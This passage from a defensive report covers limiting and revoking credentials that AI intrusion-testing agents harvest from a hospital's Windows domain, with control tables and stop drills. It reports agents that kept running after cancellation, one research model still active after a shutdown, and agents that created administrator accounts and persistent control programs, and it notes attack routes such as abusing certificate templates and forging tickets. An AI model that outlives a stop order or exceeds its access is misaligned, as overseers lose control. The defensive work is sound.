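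If the private key is in a file or in Windows' ordinary certificate store, an agent may be able to copy it and log in from any computer. A smart card or security chip prevents the agent from copying the key, but not from using it on the compromised computer.

The certificate service can be a bigger problem than stolen keys. It issues certificates from templates that specify who may request one and what it can be used for. If a template lets requesters choose the name on the certificate, an ordinary user may be able to get one in a domain administrator's name, so the agent doesn't need to harvest an administrator's credential. Faulty templates are common enough that researchers have numbered 13 types of weakness in certificate services, and GOAD includes two of them.

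The hospital can fix a template by having the service take the name from the directory, limiting who may request the certificate, and requiring a person to approve requests for powerful ones. It also has to protect the service's signing key as carefully as the domain's master key. When the hospital cleans up after an intrusion, changing a password doesn't cancel certificates issued earlier.

### The directory's database and administrative tiers

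The directory's database holds every account's current password hash and sometimes hashes of earlier passwords. An agent can read it with administrator rights on a domain controller, or from a poorly protected backup. It can also copy the directory over the network using an account with the permission that lets domain controllers keep each other up to date. Microsoft advises against running Credential Guard on domain controllers because it adds no protection for the database.

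The hospital has to keep the agent from reaching the domain controllers' database, or at least limit what each controller stores, because no setting makes a copied database harmless. A small clinic with a poorly locked server room can use a read-only domain controller, which by default doesn't store the passwords of privileged accounts.

Administrative tiers are the usual way to keep an intruder away from the database. The hospital sorts its systems into three groups: the domain controllers and anything that can control them, the other servers, and ordinary computers. Each administrator gets a separate account for each group, and no account may log in to a computer in a less sensitive group. Authentication policies can enforce this login rule for domain accounts.

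In the six-system example, ward computer A is an ordinary computer, B and C are servers, and E is a domain controller. The tiers prevent the administrator of B from logging in to A, and this rule cut the chain above. Build server C is in the wrong group because its deployment token opens E, so whoever controls C controls the domain. The hospital can either protect C as strictly as a domain controller or remove the token. If it removes the token, an agent that starts on B can still reach C, D and F, but not E.

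The group that includes the domain controllers also contains the certificate service, the servers that back up the controllers and, if the controllers are virtual machines, the physical computers that host them. Credential Guard can't protect a virtual machine from somebody who controls its host, and that person could also copy the domain database from a controller's virtual disk.

Tiers are expensive to run. A hospital with four administrators, for example, may need a dozen accounts and several extra computers. A single late-night exception can reconnect two tiers without anyone noticing.

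An operator can limit the damage from a successful test. The harness that dos Santos used proves that it can read the directory by copying the hash of one unimportant account, never the whole database. It reports that an intruder could forge tickets, without forging any itself. A testing firm that keeps to these limits doesn't end up with every password hash in the hospital on its own computers.

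### How much the controls slow an intruder

Microsoft publishes defaults and requirements for these controls, but not the share of domains that use them. Bojan, a penetration tester who wrote about Credential Guard for the SANS Internet Storm Center, says he still doesn't see it switched on in many enterprises, though this is one tester's impression. He also notes that it can break things. Use of Credential Guard should rise as organizations replace older computers, except where administrators have turned it off or bought the Pro edition of Windows.

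UT Austin uses the Protected Users group to address audit findings about lateral movement. This shows that the group is practical in a large organization, but it does not show how many intrusions the group has stopped.

The tests of AI agents provide little evidence on these controls. Dos Santos's test servers ran Windows Server 2019, which has Credential Guard off by default, and he made sure before the runs that every planted weakness was active. His agents' times therefore come from a network without most of the protections described here, and he didn't test the effect of turning any of them on.

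Judging from the list of planted weaknesses, managed service accounts would remove the guessable service passwords, LAPS would remove reused local administrator passwords, and stricter templates would close some of the certificate routes. An agent would still be able to exploit excessive directory permissions and trusted links between database servers, because it uses those with valid logins. It would probably need longer, but could still succeed.

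An intruder's speed also affects which controls to adopt first. A four-hour ticket or a slower cipher slows a human intruder, but an agent that works through the night may not need more than four hours. LAPS and long random passwords don't rely on the intruder being slow. With LAPS, for example, machine A's local password won't open machine B, however long the intruder works.

### Windows controls compared

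In the table, "elsewhere" and "in place" have the same meaning as in the table of cloud and web tokens.

| Credential | Control | Stops use elsewhere | Stops use in place | Who must switch it on | Availability in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes and ticket-granting tickets in memory | Credential Guard | Yes, by preventing copying | No | Nobody on eligible computers; otherwise an administrator | Default since Windows 11 22H2 and Server 2025, with conditions on licence and hardware; not for domain controllers |
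| Credentials in the login process | LSA protection | Makes copying harder | No | Nobody on new versions | Default since Windows 11 24H2 |
| Administrators' hashes and tickets | Protected Users | Hashes, yes; tickets, only after four hours | No | Domain administrator, for each account | Domains at the 2012 R2 level or later; empty by default |
| Administrators' passwords and hashes | Authentication policies | Yes, outside approved computers | No, on approved computers | Domain administrator | Domains at the 2012 R2 level or later; built-in Administrator exempt |
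| Local administrator passwords | LAPS | Yes | No | Domain administrator | Built into current Windows |
| Service-account passwords | Managed service accounts | Stops guessing, but not copying from the service's own server | No | Domain administrator and the service's owner | Widely available; the version that works with Credential Guard needs Server 2025 |
| Service tickets open to guessing | AES instead of RC4 | Slows guessing | No | Nobody, unless somebody has explicitly allowed RC4 | Enforced by updates since July 2026 |
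| NT hashes | NTLM restrictions | Yes, if the domain also refuses RC4 at login | No | Domain administrator | Available; old devices often need exceptions |
| Certificates | Keys in hardware and strict templates | Yes, if the key can't leave the chip | No | Administrator of the certificate service | Available; depends on each template |
| The directory's database | Administrative tiers | No, but they make the database harder to reach | No | The whole organization | A way of working, which Windows can partly enforce |

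## Revoking credentials and testing the controls

Even with every control in the last two comparison tables switched on, an agent can finish a test holding credentials that still work. The hospital and the testing firm therefore need a plan for cancelling them, whether the test has ended or somebody has ordered the agent to stop. The work goes in this order:

1. Stop the agent. The firm ends the agent's processes, including any helper agents, and saves the transcripts and logs, which hold the best available list of what the agent found.
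2. Cut live sessions. The hospital closes the agent's open logins, because a session can outlast the credential that opened it.
3. Withdraw the issued credentials and switch off their renewal.
4. Replace every harvested credential and remove everything the agent made with one.

The first three steps can take minutes if both sides have practised them, but the fourth can take weeks. That step comes last because an agent that still controls a machine can read the replacement password as easily as it read the old one. If the agent belongs to an attacker, the hospital can't stop it and has to start by cutting the affected machines off from the network. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes a tool from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, for planning the response in this case. The tool combines a database of countermeasures with software that assembles them into a plan to fit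 the attacker's techniques.

### Stopping the agent

Most agent frameworks send running work a request to stop but don't force it to. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls and finds that only killing a process forces work to stop. When an operator cancels a run in AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, it kills the programs that execute code but lets some tools and the current message finish. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, has no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, with no guarantee that each cancellation succeeds.

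An experiment in *Nexus* (2026) shows that a task can keep running after the system has recorded it as cancelled. Each task had twelve stages, and the experimenters cancelled it after the third. Software that checked for cancellation before each stage stopped there, while software that didn't check finished all twelve. The experimenters wrote the second version to ignore cancellation, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest that the hospital should ask the firm what the agent has done since the stop order, rather than what the control screen shows.

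A large operator may also miss an agent during a shutdown. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the Hugging Face intrusion by July 23, and then finding another version still running on July 29. It is now building tools that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

OpenAI has also set time limits for responding to concerning activity. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of the activity coming to light, and staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

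### What the agent leaves behind

Cancelling a credential doesn't cancel what the agent made with it, such as the two administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in June.

| What the agent made | Why it survives | Where the owner can look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another token | It has its own expiry date | The token service's records |
| An account | It has its own password or key | Accounts and group memberships created or changed since the test began |
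| A scheduled job | It runs under a stored login, perhaps weeks later | Task lists on each machine, cloud schedulers and build jobs |
| A certificate | It may be valid for years | The certificate service's records |
| A program left running | It keeps its own connection and reads new credentials as they arrive | Running programs, containers and plug-ins |

The last row matters because the program doesn't need the agent that installed it. The control program on Hugging Face's workers fetched a file of commands every five seconds from a public dataset, so any other agent that could write to the dataset could have taken over. Agents also installed plug-ins on OpenAI's package server that let them run commands there. In OpenAI's cloud account, they created load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. A load balancer isn't a credential, so an owner who looked only for accounts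 and keys would miss it.

The hospital also has to decide which credentials to replace when it can't be sure that the agent's list of harvested credentials is complete. CISA (2021) faced this question after attackers got into American agencies through SolarWinds' network software. It told one category of agencies to assume the attackers had the highest administrative credentials on the affected server if the agencies couldn't confirm that all their credential activity was benign. For the hospital, the equivalent is to replace every credential the agent could have read on each machine it entered, which is K(S) in the calculation of the reachable set. If the agent got as far as file server B, the hospital would replace both the administrator's password and the cloud key, even if the agent used only one of them. The service ticket on B expires by itself, normally within ten hours.

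Several designs would make it easier to cancel a token's descendants. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes one option, in which every token names its parent and a service checks the whole chain, so cancelling one token disables the branch below it. Each check takes longer as the chain grows. Another option is to have every token expire after about five minutes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent has to keep proving that it is still running. When the proofs stop, its descendants' credentials expire after a known delay. All of these designs work only for tokens issued by a service that follows the scheme, so they can't cancel an administrator's password hash stored on a ward computer.

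### Knowing that authority has ended

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what an operator must know before saying that an agent can no longer act. In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but another program can still pick up the queued message and complete the reservation.

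| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request, or tried to carry it out | Work already under way finishes, along with anything it started |
| The process exits | One program has ended | Remote tasks, queued messages and copied credentials carry on |
| The issuer revokes a token | Services that check with the issuer refuse that token | Tokens made from it still work, and so do services relying on an earlier check |
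| One provider reports no open work | That provider has finished | A message on its way from another provider arrives later |

Removing everything descended from the agent isn't a good answer either. The program that picks up the message may also be working for somebody else with valid authority, and the operator would cancel that work too. *VERA* (2026) focuses on agents with several parents. It points out that the usual ways of revoking certificates cancel a whole credential, when the operator needs to cancel one relationship and keep the others.

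In outline, Zhu and Wang's own procedure works like this:

1. The issuer retires the agent's grant, so that nobody can create or extend authority based on it.
2. Every system that could act on the old authority installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later request relying on the retired grant.
3. Each system reports its outstanding work and says whether it has finished, been blocked or moved to a different valid grant.
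4. Software matches each message sent between systems with a receipt. Without this, two systems could both truthfully report that they are empty while a message travels between them.
5. The software gives one of three verdicts: no path remains, a path remains, or the evidence is insufficient. Running out of time never counts as success.

They tested this only on a small scale. A worker process on the same computer tried to carry out an action it had scheduled before the stop. Cancellation alone let the action through in both runs. Retiring the grant without a fence also let it through in the only run. With both measures, the system rejected the action in both runs, and it still did so after a restart and when another process was working from out-of-date information. All 17 test cases matched the results they had specified in advance, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records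 they had deliberately altered.

The actions were harmless entries in a local record, and the tests used no network, cloud service or real credential, so they show that the software follows the design but not whether real providers could supply the evidence the design needs. Zhu and Wang accept that a provider with no way to check, block or time out old work can only produce the "insufficient evidence" verdict.

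Their proof has a more serious limit for an intrusion agent, because it assumes a complete list of the routes through which the retired grant can be used. The administrator's password on ward computer A never came from the firm's grant, so retiring the grant doesn't affect it. The software could correctly report that no route remains for the firm's grant while a copy of the password still opens file server B. The hospital could borrow the method by treating each harvested credential as its own grant. It would stop the credential from being renewed, make sure that every system that accepted it now refuses it, and then account for whatever the agent created with it.

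### Credentials that binding can't protect

Most of the credentials in the earlier tables may not work elsewhere if a thief copies them, but the ones below work from anywhere or let their holder create others that do. If one is stolen, the hospital's only remedy is to replace it.

#### Signing keys

In a planned replacement, services trust both the old and new keys for a while so that nobody gets logged out. After a theft, that overlap lets the thief keep making tokens, so the owner has to withdraw the old key at once, which forces everybody to log in again. The owner should also make sure the intruder no longer controls the server that holds the key, or the new key will be stolen too. Finally, the owner should delete any copies the intruder left behind, like the one that let OpenAI's agents back into its package server on July 19.

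On some systems, a stolen credential must be replaced twice. Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) lets staff use their Windows domain login at outside websites, which trust the signed statements AD FS issues about them. An intruder with the signing key can forge these statements for any member of staff. MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) advises replacing the signing certificate twice in rapid succession. After a single replacement, websites may still trust the stolen certificate as a second valid one. Logins at those websites may fail until they all have the new certificate, according to CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates*.

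#### The domain master key

An intruder who has the Windows domain master key, which is derived from the password of the krbtgt account, can forge a ticket for any user. *CERT EU Security Whitepaper 2014 007* (2014) notes that changing the impersonated user's password doesn't invalidate the forged ticket, because the domain controller only checks that the ticket was encrypted with the master key.

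The hospital has to reset the krbtgt password twice, because domain controllers keep its two most recent passwords. After the first reset, the stolen key becomes the previous key, which still works. The second reset removes it from the history.

Waiting between the two resets gives users' ordinary tickets time to expire, but the intruder's forged tickets also keep working during the wait. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires ten hours, the default maximum life of a ticket. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) gives the same interval and adds that it lets the first change reach every domain controller. If the hospital has set a longer ticket life, it has to wait longer. At the rate CrowdStrike gave for ARTEX, an agent could issue 15,000 commands in ten hours. An article by Microsoft staff concedes that the gap avoids disrupting services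 and pleases auditors but may bring no security benefit.

I think the choice should depend on whether anyone is still using the key. If the agent could have read the key during an agreed test but there is no sign in the records that it did, the hospital can wait the ten hours. During an attack, it should do the second reset as soon as the first has reached all the domain controllers, and plan for some services to fail. CISA warns that systems not running Windows may be unable to get new tickets until their old ones expire, and that a domain that has never changed this password may have trouble copying the change between controllers. Read-only domain controllers need a separate reset.

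The hospital can rehearse all this. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* describes how to report the current settings, run simulations, and do a real reset of test accounts before resetting the production account.

#### Certificates

A user's certificate stays valid after a password change, so the hospital has to find it in the certificate service's records and add it to the revocation list, the published list of cancelled certificates. Computers that keep a copy of the list may accept the certificate until they fetch an updated list. The certificate can be hard to find because issuing certificates is normal administrative work and an intruder's request looks much like anyone else's, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

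If the agent could have copied the certificate service's own signing key, the hospital can't rely on the service's records to find every certificate it must revoke, because an intruder with the key can make certificates elsewhere that the service never recorded. The hospital then has to revoke the service's own certificate, which takes little more than a click but invalidates every certificate the service ever issued. PKI Solutions, a consultancy, doubts that anyone who hasn't been through this understands the consequences. Wireless networks, VPNs and smart-card logins may all depend on those certificates, so the hospital needs replacements ready first.

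#### Keys shared with others

The hospital can't cancel a static key for a supplier's service by itself. It has to ask the supplier for a new key, install it in every program that used the old one, and then have the supplier cancel the old one. The last step is easy to miss because everything appears to work once the new key is installed. If the key belongs to someone outside the agreement, the firm can only tell the owner or the service that issued it.

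| Credential | Replacement | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-signing key | Create a new key and remove the old one from every service that trusts it | Everyone logs in again, and services with old copies of the trusted keys fail |
| AD FS signing certificate | Replace it twice in rapid succession | Outside logins fail until each partner has the new certificate |
| Domain master key | Reset the krbtgt password twice | Ten hours' wait, or service failures |
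| One user's certificate | Revoke it by name | Finding it, and a delay while computers fetch the new list |
| Certificate service's key | Revoke the service's certificate and reissue everything | Possibly weeks of work across the organization |
| Supplier's static key | Get a new key, install it everywhere, then have the supplier cancel the old one | Depends on the supplier's speed and on finding every program that uses the key |

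A laboratory can avoid most of this by deleting its test network and building a new one with new keys. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster, database and storage in July, but it still had to deal with files its agents had put in an outside company's storage. A covert operator can stop its agent and revoke the credentials it issued, but any accounts or scheduled jobs the agent created will stay on the target's systems until the owner finds them or the operator sends something back in to remove them.

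### Testing before a real agent runs

The hospital and the firm can check most of these arrangements in advance by using a person or a simple script in place of the agent. Four tests cover the main points.

#### Replaying planted credentials

The testers create one credential of each kind, with no access to patient data, and put each where an agent would look. They use each credential first from its own machine, to confirm that it works, and then from the wrong machines. Without the first test, a refusal might only mean that the credential was broken from the start. The wrong machines have to include one inside the hospital's network as well as one outside, since a rule based on network addresses will stop only the one outside.

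One test of each kind isn't enough if settings vary between machines. If 54 of the hospital's 400 ward computers had Credential Guard switched off, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Reading the setting from every computer is safer, and the replay test can then check that the setting works.

#### Decoy credentials

A decoy is a credential that no person or program has any reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it should trigger an alarm. The hospital might put one in a script on file server B and another in a cloud settings file. Neither should give access to anything. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, along with automated programs that regularly test its controls, but it hasn't published results for either.

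The hospital can test each decoy by using it and timing how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can act. The agent's instructions should not mention the decoys, because the agent could then avoid them. A decoy sets off an alarm only when somebody uses it, so an agent could take the administrator's real hash without triggering one. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

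#### Matching logins to issued identities

The firm keeps a list of every identity it has issued, and the hospital compares its login records with that list. To find forged tokens, 1898 & Co., a security consultancy, suggests searching for sign-ins at outside websites that have no matching record of AD FS issuing a token. The same check works for other systems that record both what they issue and what they accept.

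A stolen but genuine credential passes this check because somebody did issue it to a different holder. To catch it, the hospital also has to compare the machine and the time of the login. An administrator's login from a ward computer at three in the morning should stand out even though the account is real. The testers can check the matching by making a few such logins without telling the person who reads the records.

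#### A timed stop drill

To test revocation, a script takes the agent's place and keeps logging in with several credentials, some issued and some planted. Someone gives the stop order without warning the staff who will carry it out, and the testers record when each credential last worked. They should also leave a scheduled job and an open session behind, as a real agent might.

### Three measures, with an example

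The sources describe parts of these tests, and *Nexus* counts actions taken after a cancellation, but none of them gives measures for the whole arrangement. This report proposes the three measures below, and the figures in the example are invented.

**Share of planted credentials refused.** The hospital plants eight credentials and gets these results:

| Planted credential | Control | From its own machine | From another machine |
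| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud role credentials | Network condition | Accepted | Refused |
| OAuth token | DPoP, with the key in a chip | Accepted | Refused |
| Microsoft sign-in token | Token Protection | Accepted | Refused |
| Administrator's password | Authentication policy | Accepted | Refused |
| Browser cookie | Device-bound session | Accepted | Accepted until it expired |
| Kubernetes token | Binding to a pod | Accepted | Accepted |
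| Service-account password | Long random password | Accepted | Accepted |
| Supplier's static key | None | Accepted | Accepted |

The share refused is four out of eight (50 percent) from another machine and zero from the credential's own machine. The hospital should report these figures separately, because the combined figure of 25 percent hides the difference. If the hospital then makes the Kubernetes API server unreachable from the other machine, and the supplier agrees to accept the key only from one address, the share refused from another machine rises to 75 percent. The share refused from the credential's own machine stays at zero, because none of these controls stops use there.

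The percentage also gives a nurse's cookie the same weight as a key to the build server. For each credential that still works, the hospital should list the systems it opens and recalculate the reachable set.

The test measures the minutes from the stop order to the last successful login. The order comes at 14:00. The firm kills the agent at 14:02, but a copy of a 15-minute token, issued at 13:54, works in another program until 14:09. A scheduled job on file server B also logs in every half hour with the service-account password. The hospital finds the job in its records and changes the password at 15:40. The job's last successful login is at 15:30, so the result is 90 minutes.

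If the testers had stopped watching at 14:25, they would have reported nine minutes. They need to keep watching for longer than both the interval between runs of any job they planted and the lifetime of any token. They should also note the last command in any session that was already open at 14:00, because the measure would miss a session that continues without a new login. The hospital might reasonably set a 15-minute limit for issued credentials, which matches their lifetime, and agree a separate limit for harvested ones before the test starts.

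The hospital recorded 46 logins from ward computer A during the drill. The firm's staff account made 30 of them, and the nurse working there made 11. The other five used credentials that nobody had issued to the agent or to the computer's usual user. Three used the administrator's account, one used an account created 20 minutes earlier, and one used a token that the token service had no record of issuing.

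The testers made all five logins on purpose, so the hospital's staff should find every one. If they find only the last two, they are checking whether an identity exists but not who should be using it, and a real agent with a stolen password would go unnoticed. In the real test, the hospital should be able to match every login of this kind to a recorded approval. Any login it can't match should trigger the stop order.

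Test results go out of date quickly. OpenAI says production systems change fast and several harmless-looking changes can together create a security gap, so it recommends that organizations keep using their own agents to try to break their controls. A hospital with less money could repeat the replay test after each major change to its login systems, and the stop drill before each engagement, since the people who would carry out the stop order may have changed.
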